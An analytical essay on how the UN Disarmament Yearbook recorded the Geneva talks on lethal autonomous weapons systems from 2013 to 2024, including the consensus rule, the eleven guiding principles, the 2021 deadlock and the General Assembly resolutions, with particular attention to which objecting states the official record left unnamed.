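# The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook and its record of the autonomous weapons talks

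## What the Yearbook is and which talks it records

The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook is an annual account of what governments and international bodies have done about disarmament and arms control. Each volume covers one calendar year, and the first covers 1976. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, writes and publishes it. The user's guide to *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook 2024* (2025) describes the series as a concise reference tool for diplomats, researchers, students and the general public.

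Most of the Yearbook deals with older subjects such as nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons and landmines. Since the volume for 2013 it has also covered the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action). More recently it has added the UN's discussions of military AI, meaning any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. The weapons talks take place mainly in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNODA produces the Yearbook and also runs the secretariat of those talks, so the people who keep the record work close to the events they describe.

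### Origin and mandate

Two retrospective volumes came first. The Disarmament Affairs Division, then the Secretariat's disarmament staff, prepared *Disarmament Yearbook, 1945–1970* (1970) after the General Assembly approved it by consensus. The division wrote *Disarmament Yearbook, 1970–1975* (1976) after another Assembly decision.

The annual Yearbook grew out of the work of a committee, open to all member states, that the General Assembly set up in December 1975 to review the UN's role in disarmament. Inga Thorsson of Sweden chaired it, and a Swedish working paper was the basis for its discussions. One of its tasks was to find better ways of keeping governments and the public informed. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Review of the Role* (1976) recommends, in paragraph 7 of its proposals, a yearbook published in all the Assembly's working languages before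 each regular session. It was to contain a "descriptive review" of the main developments and negotiations, and a summary of the Assembly's resolutions and the proposals behind them. It was also to include the texts of new treaties, a report on the status of existing ones, and the conclusions of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Figures on military spending and the arms trade would be added once states had agreed on comparable ways of measuring them.

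In resolution 31/90 of 14 December 1976, the Assembly endorsed the committee's proposals as a package and asked the Secretary-General to carry out those within his responsibility. The resolution's operative paragraphs do not use the word "Yearbook", so anyone looking for the actual instructions has to go back to paragraph 7. The Secretariat read the resolution as its mandate from early on. UNODA's *Introduction* (1978), from the third volume, cites it as the basis of the series. The first annual volume, *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (1977), covers 1976, which is why UNODA sometimes dates the series from 1976 and sometimes from 1977.

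In the mandate, the states asked the Secretariat for a "descriptive" account of negotiations, not a judgment of who was right or why the talks failed.

### Authors, chapters and format

UNODA staff write the Yearbook under the overall direction of the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, the UN official who heads the office. Izumi Nakamitsu was High Representative and Diane Barnes was editor-in-chief for both the 2019 and 2024 volumes. The 2024 acknowledgements list about 80 writers and contributors, and include thanks to colleagues from other UN funds, programmes and organisations. The 2019 volume, UNODA's *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2020), lists more than 50. Neither list shows who wrote which chapter or passage.

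The narrative has had the same eight chapters since 2019. The first three deal with nuclear arms, biological and chemical weapons, and conventional weapons. After a chapter on disarmament in each region comes one on emerging issues and others that cut across categories, and then one on gender, which was new in 2019. The last two cover the disarmament machinery (the bodies where states debate and negotiate) and UNODA's own outreach.

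The Yearbook covers the talks on autonomous weapons in its chapter on conventional weapons because they take place under the CCW. Other chapters may also contain relevant material. The 2019 volume has a section on new weapons technologies in its gender chapter, another on developments in science and technology in its chapter on emerging issues, and a long account of the General Assembly's debates in its chapter on disarmament machinery.

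The format has changed twice. Until 2006 the Assembly's disarmament resolutions appeared in a separate booklet. From the Assembly session that opened in 2007, UNODA printed them in Part I of the Yearbook, together with the voting patterns, and put the narrative in Part II. UNODA's *The United Nations disarmament yearbook* (2022), which covers 2021, was the last volume in two parts. With volume 47, which covers 2022, the office returned to a single narrative volume. Nakamitsu (2023) explained in her *Foreword* that the resolutions and votes had moved to one online database and the details of treaties to another. Readers who want to know how a state voted on a disarmament resolution after 2021 therefore need the database.

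### The claim to objectivity

In her foreword to the 2024 volume, Nakamitsu wrote that the Yearbook had provided "an objective record" of multilateral disarmament for nearly five decades. She had already promised "a consistent source of objective information" in her foreword for 2019, and UNODA's *Publications Library* still advertises "comprehensive, objective coverage".

It more likely means that the writers try not to take sides between states, though they do not always succeed. It can hardly mean that the office is indifferent to the outcome, because the same 2024 foreword describes the Yearbook's mission as documenting efforts to advance peace through disarmament, and the last chapter of every recent volume is an account of UNODA's own outreach work. The nuclear chapter for 2019 says that the United States had announced its withdrawal from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles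 "due to continued violations by the Russian Federation". The footnote cites a US State Department statement, and Russia denied the violations, but the sentence presents them as fact. The 2024 volume is more careful with China, mentioning widespread reports that the country's nuclear arsenal was growing fast and adding that China denied it.

These passages also show that UNODA is willing to name states when it describes a dispute, so a general rule against naming governments would not explain an entry on autonomous weapons that leaves out who objected to what.

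### UNODA as secretariat of the talks

The CCW's member states, called High Contracting Parties, created a small Implementation Support Unit in 2009 to run their meetings. The unit is in UNODA's Geneva branch. According to UNODA's *CCW Implementation Support Unit*, the unit's tasks include preparing documents for the meetings and helping states apply the treaty.

The CCW Implementation Support Unit handles much more than logistics. Its *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2023) describes it as the "substantive secretariat" of the CCW. For that year's sessions on autonomous weapons, its staff advised the chair on substance and procedure and helped him prepare the agenda and timetables, analyse states' proposals and draft the final report. They also helped the chair of the annual meeting of the parties negotiate the mandate for the following year's talks.

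Some of the people who staff the CCW meetings also work on the Yearbook. The United Nations (2017) report of that year's annual meeting lists the director of UNODA's Geneva branch as the meeting's Secretary-General and Melanie Gerber, a political affairs officer, as a member of its secretariat. Gerber is also among the writers and contributors of the Yearbook for 2019 and for 2024. UNODA probably used its CCW staff for the Yearbook's CCW passages, though this does not prove that Gerber wrote them.

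The record comes from people who were in the room and know the documents, which is an obvious advantage. But the unit's work depends on the confidence of every party to the treaty, including those that block decisions, and the parties' annual contributions fund it. Its staff therefore have a professional reason to describe a failed meeting gently. When an entry summarises the final report of a session, UNODA may also be summarising a text that its own staff helped to draft, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is complete.

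### How the CCW works

The CCW bans or restricts the use of particular conventional weapons that, in the words of its full title, may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that it had 128 parties in November 2026. The Convention is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols annexed to it. Amended Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps, Protocol III covers incendiary weapons, and Protocol V covers unexploded munitions left after a war.

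States join each protocol separately, so membership varies. In 2023 the support unit said that 52 states, or 49 per cent of the parties, had sent in reports under Amended Protocol II, and 46 states, or 47 per cent, had done so under Protocol V. Those figures imply about 106 parties to Amended Protocol II and 98 to Protocol V. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that chose to join it.

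The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. Between these meetings, they can ask experts to study a weapon or negotiate a new protocol, as the United Nations' *Meetings and documents* explains. For autonomous weapons, they use a Group of Governmental Experts, which first reported in 2017.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts is more like a conference of delegations than a small panel advising the Secretary-General, which is what the name usually means elsewhere in the UN. All High Contracting Parties belong to it, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. The Group cannot adopt a treaty. Its conclusions go to the parties, who decide what to do with them at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference. Under the mandate in the United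 Nations (2025) report of the annual meeting, the Group was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding.

### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

Adedeji Ebo, the director of UNODA, and Katherine Prizeman, a political affairs officer there, have both worked on the Yearbook. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), they define consensus as the absence of a formal objection, which differs from unanimity. A state can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on the record and still let the text pass. If it objects, the text fails, however many states are in favour. Ebo and Prizeman report that some governments now regard the practice as a de facto veto.

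The CCW's basic rules hardly mention consensus, so the requirement rests on a cross-reference and on unbroken practice. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) provides only that the conference shall take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention. Under Article 8, as the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out, new protocols are adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which the parties had negotiated by consensus. When the 2006 conference adopted its rules, the United Nations summary record noted that the parties had never taken a decision by vote. The requirement is less open to argument for the Group, because the parties wrote "by consensus" into its mandate.

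Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) argues that this way of working let a few countries prevent progress on autonomous and incendiary weapons at that year's Review Conference. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it is not neutral, but UNODA's own officials describe the same mechanism. Countries can also object to procedure. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the role of observers, and *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) recounts how the parties met informally instead. At the Review Conference of November 2026, the sticking point was the verb "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

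Consensus also affects what there is to record, because a final report contains the wording that no state objected to. It may omit proposals that most states supported, and it may not name the state that blocked them.

States can also work through the General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, includes all UN member states and can vote. Ebo and Prizeman count 63 proposals that the committee adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session, in 2025. States put 49 of them to a vote and also voted 160 times on separate paragraphs. No single state can block a resolution there, and the votes show states' positions. However, Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations. Ebo and Prizeman add that negotiators are less likely to accept wording as already agreed if it comes from a text that states adopted by vote.

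### A subject without a definition

States have never agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapons system is. UNODA (2023) noted this in an informal document for a model UN conference and broadly described such systems as weapons systems that use autonomy "to select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This description omits the word "lethal", so it also covers systems that apply force without killing anyone. It is also unclear whether a person who switches a system on and leaves it to find its own targets has intervened.

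The definition would determine which weapons a ban covers and what states that already have such systems might have to give up. This is one reason states have disputed the definition instead of settling it first. The Group's official title avoids the problem by referring to "emerging technologies in the area of" such weapons. In 2023, at the chair's request, the support unit compiled the definitions and characterisations that parties had put forward, and labelled the list non-exhaustive. When the Yearbook reports that delegations discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems, they may not all have been talking about the same weapons.

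## The entries for 2013 to 2019: from a new subject to eleven agreed principles

The Yearbook's first entry on autonomous weapons, in the volume for 2013, took its definition from Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Heyns was an independent human rights expert who investigated unlawful killings and reported to the UN Human Rights Council. His 2013 report defined "lethal autonomous robots" as weapons systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. UNODA also used much the same words in its own voice to state that no country was yet deploying such weapons, though whether that was true depended on what counted as "intervention", which was unsettled.

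### The 2013 entry

UNODA put "autonomous weapons" in chapter V, on emerging and cross-cutting issues, just before explosive weapons in populated areas. It opened the chapter with an extract from "Killer Robots and the Rule of Law", an article by Angela Kane, then High Representative. Kane asked states to show restraint and openness when developing or testing such weapons. She thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could supply the outline of a code of conduct. The extract shows that the office had views on the subject, though the entry itself is mostly a plain account of meetings.

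Most of those meetings took place outside the CCW. UNODA credited Heyns and a new coalition of non-governmental organisations with turning autonomous weapons into a disarmament issue. The Human Rights Council discussed his report on 30 May. By UNODA's count, at least 22 of the 36 governments and other participants addressed autonomous weapons.

The entry lists three recommendations from Heyns. States should suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of the weapons until they agree on international rules. The High Commissioner for Human Rights should convene a high-level panel to propose a framework. The UN should press for openness and ask states how they check new weapons against international law. Heyns is blunter in the summary at the front of his report, *Informe del Relator Especial sobre las ejecuciones extrajudiciales, sumarias o arbitrarias* (Spanish edition), where he warns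 that deploying the robots might be unacceptable because nobody could set up an adequate system of responsibility for them. UNODA left this warning out of its summary of his conclusions, although the entry's general list of concerns includes accountability.

The entry records that governments at the Council disagreed, but it is vague about who they were. It reports that "a number of delegations" wanted bans or restrictions. The French text introduces the opposing view, that existing law was sufficient and a ban unnecessary, with the impersonal "il a également été dit" ("it was also said") and doesn't attribute it to anyone.

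UNODA was just as vague about the First Committee. It wrote that "a number of delegations" raised the subject, but did not name or count them. The committee took no decision. UNODA did state that the committee was taking up the subject for the first time, so earlier volumes had no such debate to record, though one of them may still mention the subject in passing.

In November 2013 the parties to the CCW decided to hold an informal meeting of experts from 13 to 16 May 2014, and asked its chair to report objectively on the discussions. UNODA says this decision followed a key recommendation in Heyns's report. That is doubtful, because none of the three recommendations the entry lists from the report mentions the CCW. The closest match in the entry is advice from the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which wanted a thorough study first, and then a coordinated effort in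 the UN or in an existing forum "such as" the CCW. Heyns had asked for a moratorium and a panel under the UN's human rights chief, and the parties agreed to neither, so UNODA's sentence suggests that they accepted more of his report than they did.

### From informal meetings to the Group, 2014 to 2018

The United Nations (2014) called the May 2014 meeting the first step in examining the implications of autonomous weapons, and reported record attendance. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a ban, puts the number of countries at 87 in *Nations confront killer robots challenge*. UNODA both kept the record and took part in the meeting. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the office among those who discussed the technology there.

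The talks did not bring states much closer. The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reports "stark divisions" at the CCW's annual meeting that November, where states still agreed to hold a second round of talks in April 2015.

Meanwhile, the subject moved to the Yearbook's chapter on conventional weapons. *Emerging, cross-cutting and other issues* (United Nations, 2015), chapter V of the volume for 2014, mentions lethal autonomous weapons in its opening passage, together with cyberweapons and "countless other diabolical inventions". In the volume for 2015, UNODA covered them at length in chapter III, on conventional weapons, and more briefly in chapter V. By 2019 the main entry was in the conventional weapons chapter. The move had begun by 2015 at the latest, once the CCW was holding regular meetings on the subject.

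The two accounts for 2015 differ in how much disagreement they report over "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep a real say over each use of force. In chapter III, UNODA described an "intense debate" in Geneva, where several delegations thought the concept vague and unhelpful while others wanted to explore it further. In chapter V, UNODA wrote that many states and civil society groups were promoting it as a principle for every attack. The chapter mentions differing views on how much control was necessary, but not that some delegations rejected the concept. One reason may be that chapter V also draws on the First Committee, where more than 30 states and five groups of states spoke about autonomous weapons that autumn and many of them favoured such control.

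Chapter III is the fuller of the two. It covers the military case for the weapons, including better protection for a state's own troops, and the argument over whether national legal reviews of new weapons could build trust between states. A footnote names the 24 states that spoke about autonomous weapons at the annual meeting in November 2015 and five other bodies that did so, including the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The list includes China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but UNODA did not record what any of them said. In the main text, "some delegations" wanted more discussion and "others" considered starting negotiations in a group of governmental experts.

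The November 2015 meeting allowed the experts who would meet in April 2016, for the first time, to agree by consensus on recommendations to that year's Review Conference. In December 2016 the conference set up the Group. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported in its *CCW Report* that the vast majority of the states that spoke on the subject wanted the Group to meet in 2017. There was less agreement about its purpose. SIPRI described a conference split between states that wanted new measures on several kinds of weapon and states that thought existing law sufficient, much the same division that UNODA had recorded in 2013. Both sides could accept a Group, presumably because creating one did not commit them to any result.

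The Group first met on 13–17 November 2017. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists conclusions that reappeared in later texts, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to all weapons systems and that states remain responsible for the new weapons they deploy. The Group met twice in 2018, on 9–13 April and 27–31 August, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

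Accounts of that year differ in how much disagreement they report. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* summarises what the Group agreed, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. SIPRI reported that states did not agree on the way forward and only extended the Group's mandate into 2019. Stop Killer Robots' *2018 Activity Report* (2021) says that Russia, the United States, Australia, Israel and South Korea "repeatedly dismissed" calls to start negotiations, as they had in previous years. The coalition wants a treaty and had good reason to embarrass these governments, but its list is easy to check against their own statements, and readers would most want to know which states dismissed these calls.

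### The 2019 entry

The Group's 2018 report also contained ten possible guiding principles, which became the main achievement of the following year. The Yearbook for 2019 covers the Group in four paragraphs on pages 110–112.

In the first paragraph, UNODA described the meetings of 25–29 March and 20–21 August as the Group's "third session", counting one session per year. The talks took seven days, down from ten in 2018, but UNODA did not mention or explain the drop. Just before this passage, it did report that a shortage of money had left the CCW's support unit with only partial and temporary staff, but said that all the planned meetings took place.

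UNODA then reported that the Group "achieved consensus on a substantive report". It said the report contained conclusions, areas for further clarification or review, and an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction and compliance with international law. The entry does not give any of the conclusions or identify the areas. Its only trace of the argument over whether there should be a treaty is in a footnote listing the five agenda items. The last item, on possible options for dealing with the weapons, was to proceed "without prejudging policy outcomes".

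The second paragraph covers the annual meeting of the parties in November, which endorsed the eleven principles and extended the Group's work through 2020 and 2021. The Group was to consider the principles, the legal, technological and military aspects of the subject, and its own earlier conclusions. It was to draw on these for the "clarification, consideration and development" of parts of what the parties called a "normative and operational framework". UNODA reproduced this wording without comment. The wording is hard to follow, probably because states with different aims had to agree on it. A state that wanted a treaty could read "development" as a step towards one, while a state that thought existing law sufficient could stop at "clarification".

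In the third paragraph, UNODA described the Alliance for Multilateralism, which the foreign ministers of Germany and France had launched on 2 April. The Alliance presented a declaration affirming the eleven principles at the General Assembly in September. The footnote dates this declaration to 2 April, which can hardly be right, because the Group did not adopt the report containing the eleventh principle until August. UNODA seems to have used the date of the Alliance's launch by mistake.

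The last paragraph is about Secretary-General António Guterres. In a message to the Group on 25 March, he repeated his view that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant and should be prohibited by international law". In a November interview with *Wired*, he took the same position and noted that the world had not agreed on how to regulate the technology.

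### What the eleven principles contain

UNODA described only the eleventh principle, and that in half a sentence. For the others, the reader has to follow a footnote to the report of the November meeting, or go to another publication such as the yearbook of SIPRI, which prints them in a box. In short, they are:

- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including any lethal autonomous ones.
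- Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. Its extent and quality depend on factors such as the setting and the weapon's capabilities.
- States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
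- A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
- States should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that the weapons will spread or fall into the hands of terrorists.
- Risk assessment and risk reduction should be part of design, testing and deployment.
- States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law.
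- Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- Measures under the CCW should not hold back peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- The CCW is an appropriate framework for dealing with the subject.

The third principle in this list is the one the Group added in 2019. It deals with the question that divided delegations in 2015, but now uses the term "human-machine interaction", which no one needs to object to because it does not specify any amount of control. The principles do not ban or restrict any weapon, and several restate duties states already had. Supporters of a treaty could point to the second and third, and states that saw military or legal advantages in autonomy could point to the eighth. The parties adopted the list without prejudice to the result of later discussions.

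That was still more than the CCW had produced on autonomous weapons in the previous five years, and UNODA was right to put the endorsement near the top of its entry. But a reader who sees only the phrase "11 guiding principles" could easily assume the principles are firmer than they are.

### What UNODA left out

Apart from the contents of the principles, the entry's main omission is the argument that produced them. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists who spoke on 20 August, when the Group discussed the chair's draft of its conclusions. At least 28 states spoke, Russia first, as did the European Union and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Group had only that day and the next to finish its report. The list does not give the speakers' positions, but it shows that the conclusions were debated at length in a short session,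 which the entry does not mention. UNODA also did not name the Group's chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, although its volume for 2015 named Michael Biontino of Germany, who chaired that year's informal meeting of experts.

In these four paragraphs, UNODA named only two governments, Germany and France, for founding the Alliance. It named none of the five governments that Stop Killer Robots had accused of blocking negotiations the year before, and none of the states that were asking for a ban. It also did not mention campaigners, whom it had credited in 2013 with putting the subject on the agenda.

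Its account of the Secretary-General's message is also milder than the message was, because UNODA included his opinion of the weapons but left out his impatience with the delegates. Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN*, a repost of a UN news story, has more of the text. Guterres told the Group that it was time "to deliver" and that its task was to narrow its differences. He warned that "the world is watching, the clock is ticking", and that others were less hopeful than he was.

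The entry is therefore somewhat lopsided. Its one strong opinion is the Secretary-General's call for prohibition, and it includes nothing from the governments that disagreed with him. They might well regard this as unfair, since the entry is the UN's own account of the year.

### The case for reticence

There is a decent case for writing an official record this way, apart from the General Assembly's request for a descriptive one. If a government let through a text it disliked and a UN publication then named that government as the obstacle, it would have less reason to give way next time.

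Describing other people's positions is also risky. The chair of the 2015 expert meeting summarised the discussions "under his own responsibility", so that no government was bound by his summary. UNODA cannot do the same, because everything it prints in the Yearbook carries the name of the United Nations.

However, UNODA has not applied this caution evenly. In the 2015 volume, it reported what Afghanistan, Colombia and Mali each told a CCW meeting about homemade bombs, a problem on which states were broadly cooperating. States disagreed about the need for new rules on anti-vehicle mines, and in covering that debate UNODA listed the speakers in a footnote and wrote of "some delegations" and "others", exactly as it did for autonomous weapons. But it named both sides of a dispute over a proposed treaty on weapons in space, citing the comments of China and Russia and the American analysis they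 were answering. So UNODA will identify opponents when it has published papers to cite. Delegations' statements on autonomous weapons were also public, and the office could have cited them.

Even if UNODA had good reasons not to name anyone, it could have reported that governments disagreed, as it did in 2015 when it wrote that delegations were divided over meaningful human control without saying which ones. The 2019 entry mentions no such division in the Group. The foreword to the same volume, the United Nations' *2019 UN Disarmament Yearbook*, promises a "comprehensive and authoritative guide" to the year. The entry reliably records the Group's formal decisions in 2019 but gives readers a poor idea of how far apart the governments still were.

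## The entries for 2020 to 2024: deadlock, the General Assembly and military AI

When the parties to the CCW endorsed the guiding principles in 2019, they gave the Group two more years to consider what rules, if any, should follow. The pandemic disrupted the first year. Bruun reported for SIPRI in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the Group could resume meeting in person only in 2021. In September 2020 the chair produced a paper on what governments' written comments on the principles had in common. The Group still had to prepare recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but it failed to agree on any substantive ones.

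### The failure to agree in 2021

The Group met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Its chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, drafted a paper that combined governments' proposals. He wanted the Review Conference to adopt a political declaration based on it and to let the Group work towards an "instrument". By 8 December the Group could agree on only a few paragraphs. It recorded in one of them that it had considered different proposals for conclusions and recommendations, "but no consensus was reached". The chair's text became his own summary, which carried less weight than a text agreed by the Group.

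A Yearbook writer who kept to the Group's agreed paragraphs, much as UNODA did for 2019, could report the failure but would have little to say about who had objected or why. Bruun could say much more because she worked from the UN's audio recordings of the sessions and cited them statement by statement. On her account, the main disputes were these:

| Issue | Objections | What others wanted |
|---|---|---|
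| Scope of the talks | India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping to "lethal" weapons | Most delegations wanted to cover all autonomous weapons |
| Standard for human involvement | Canada, Israel and the United States opposed the term "human control" | Most delegations preferred that term |
| Political declaration | India, Russia, Turkey and the United States objected to the chair's draft | Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted more than a restatement of the guiding principles |
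| Next mandate | India and Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate | Brazil, Chile, Mexico and the African Group, among others, wanted to negotiate a treaty |

Among the objectors, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, though it would accept a manual or a compendium of the rules. Palestine and the Philippines were wary even of a compendium, because it might suggest that existing law was sufficient. The United States, another objector, promoted a code of conduct and argued that autonomous weapons could sometimes improve ethical standards, because they might be more accurate and keep soldiers out of danger. France and Japan agreed with Russia and the United States that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement and that giving some tasks to machines could improve compliance with it.

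Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied that the law demands value judgements, which people cannot delegate to a machine. An attacker has to decide, for example, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Much of the dispute is about whether that decision is a calculation or a moral judgement. A good enough machine might do a calculation better than a frightened soldier, but a person would still have to make a moral judgement, however good the software.

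According to Bruun, many delegations considered Russia's opposition a significant obstacle. Sixteen states, including Belgium, the chair's country, complained in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". But India objected on as many of the four issues in the table as Russia did, and the United States objected on two. An entry that blamed only Russia would also have been misleading. A short list of which states opposed what would have been fair to everyone, and it could have been checked against the recordings.

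The Review Conference saved the talks by adopting a compromise under which the Group would "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It gave the Group 10 days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

### The 2023 conclusions and the mandate to 2026

The next substantive result came in 2023. The preview edition of that year's Yearbook covers the Group in one paragraph of the chapter on emerging issues. Unlike the 2019 entry, it includes some of the Group's conclusions. The Group concluded that states must ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law throughout their life cycle. When necessary, states should also limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train and instruct its operators.

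This is more concrete than the guiding principles, but "when necessary" is vague, and the paragraph does not specify who decides. UNODA also left out the history of the limit on targets. In 2021 the ICRC proposed that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, and never people. Bruun reported that France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted this was legally feasible, and that the Group did not accept it. Two years later states agreed that they should sometimes limit the targets, but did not specify which ones.

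In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". UNODA wrote in the 2024 volume that the Group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026 and finish its work as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025. In 2021 the United States and others had worried that the word "instrument" implied a binding treaty. The clause about its nature presumably made the word acceptable, but it also postponed the main argument, over whether the instrument should be binding.

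### The 2024 entry

The main passage on the Group in the 2024 volume is four paragraphs long, the same as in 2019. UNODA named the chair this time, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, and explained what the Group worked on. It met for 10 days and discussed proposals under headings that he had suggested. It then turned to his "rolling text", a working draft with elements on five subjects:

- a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems, for the purpose of the Group's work only
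- the application of international humanitarian law to them
- prohibitions and restrictions
- other measures to ensure compliance with humanitarian law
- accountability

Stop Killer Robots called the introduction of the rolling text the highlight of the chair's report on the year. It was certainly a practical advance, since delegations could now argue over specific sentences. They argued most visibly about the first subject, the characterization of autonomous weapons, which the Group had still not settled after a decade of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised versions of the characterization dated 27, 28 and 30 August, during one five-day session, and an update of the rolling text on 8 November.

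The entry does not mention this or any disagreement over the five elements. UNODA wrote that there was no final report because the Group planned to continue working on the rolling text the following year. This explanation is partly reasonable, since the mandate ran to 2026 and the Group had not missed a deadline, but it makes the lack of a report sound like a matter of scheduling.

Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, gave a much gloomier account of the August session for Reaching Critical Will. She wrote that the Group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome and blamed what she called minority rule, meaning that a few states could hold back the rest. Her organisation campaigns against these weapons, so a modest text was always likely to disappoint it. The only assessment that UNODA reported was from the Group's chair, in den Bosch, who told the First Committee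 in October that he was optimistic about its progress. A chair has to keep every delegation in the talks and can hardly announce that they are going badly, so his optimism is not much evidence either. The three revisions in a week fit both accounts, since delegations were working hard but were stuck on the first item.

### "One High Contracting Party"

UNODA was equally discreet about the annual meeting of November 2024, which had to be held informally because Russia objected to observers. According to Varella, Russia had also tried to obstruct civil society at earlier CCW meetings. UNODA attributed the 2024 objections only to "one High Contracting Party". Objections to observers also prevented the conferences on two of the CCW's protocols from beginning their substantive work that week, but UNODA mentioned only "disagreement" and did not say how many states were responsible.

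UNODA named Russia elsewhere in the volume. It reported that Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space, and gave Russia's reasons. In the preview edition's chapter on gender, it also recorded that Russia opposed linking the prevention of sexual violence in war to disarmament. UNODA's position as the CCW's secretariat probably explains the anonymity better than the public nature of Security Council meetings and votes does, because Russia's role in November was also publicly known.

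### The General Assembly takes up the subject

Bruun ended her account of 2021 by asking whether the supporters of a treaty would start looking outside the CCW, and they did. Conferences on autonomous weapons took place in Austria, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Trinidad and Tobago in 2023 and 2024, according to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. More importantly, the treaty's supporters went to the General Assembly.

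On 22 December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The Geneva talks decide by consensus, so Russia or India alone could have blocked the same text there. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back.

The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88, 2024) is 179 pages long and contains the views of 47 states and groups of states and of the ICRC, along with 28 civil society entries. UNODA described it in one paragraph, which listed the topics addressed, such as definitions and "potential benefits", but did not report what any government thought about them. The paragraph then set out António Guterres's own conclusions in some detail, above all his call for a binding treaty by 2026.

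This is the same imbalance as in 2019. The paragraph gives the Secretary-General's position but omits that some governments oppose a treaty or think existing law is enough. Individual governments' positions are in the report itself and in digests such as Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), which covers them state by state. Argentina, for example, supports negotiating a binding instrument. The digest is convenient, but its publisher wants a treaty, so it is worth checking against the original submissions.

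Guterres had already appealed for a treaty in October 2023, jointly with the president of the ICRC, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024). The institute, a non-profit, also favours a treaty and expects it to have two tiers, with a ban on systems that operate without meaningful human control *or* that target people, and limits on the rest. In UNODA's summary, Guterres would ban weapons that function without human control or oversight *and* that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Read literally, this would ban only weapons that meet both conditions, and using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. Guterres may not have meant anything so narrow, and A/79/88 is the better source for the exact scope of his proposal.

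The Assembly returned to the subject on 2 December 2024 with resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, again led by Austria. It called for informal consultations in 2025 to support the Group's work, not replace it. In den Bosch himself briefed the consultations. The resolution credits the Group with "significant progress", although Varella had written the talks off three months earlier. The sponsors may have praised the Geneva talks to help win a large majority.

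The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. UNODA reported only that "a large majority" had adopted it and that there were many votes on individual paragraphs. Since the volume for 2022, the office has left voting records to its database, but not consistently. In the same volume it printed the exact votes on two failed Russian amendments about weapons in space, 41-66-49 and 42-65-49. The missing figures matter because they show how few states opposed the resolution outright. The 166 states voted for a round of consultations, which does not show that they wanted a treaty.

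### Military AI becomes a separate subject

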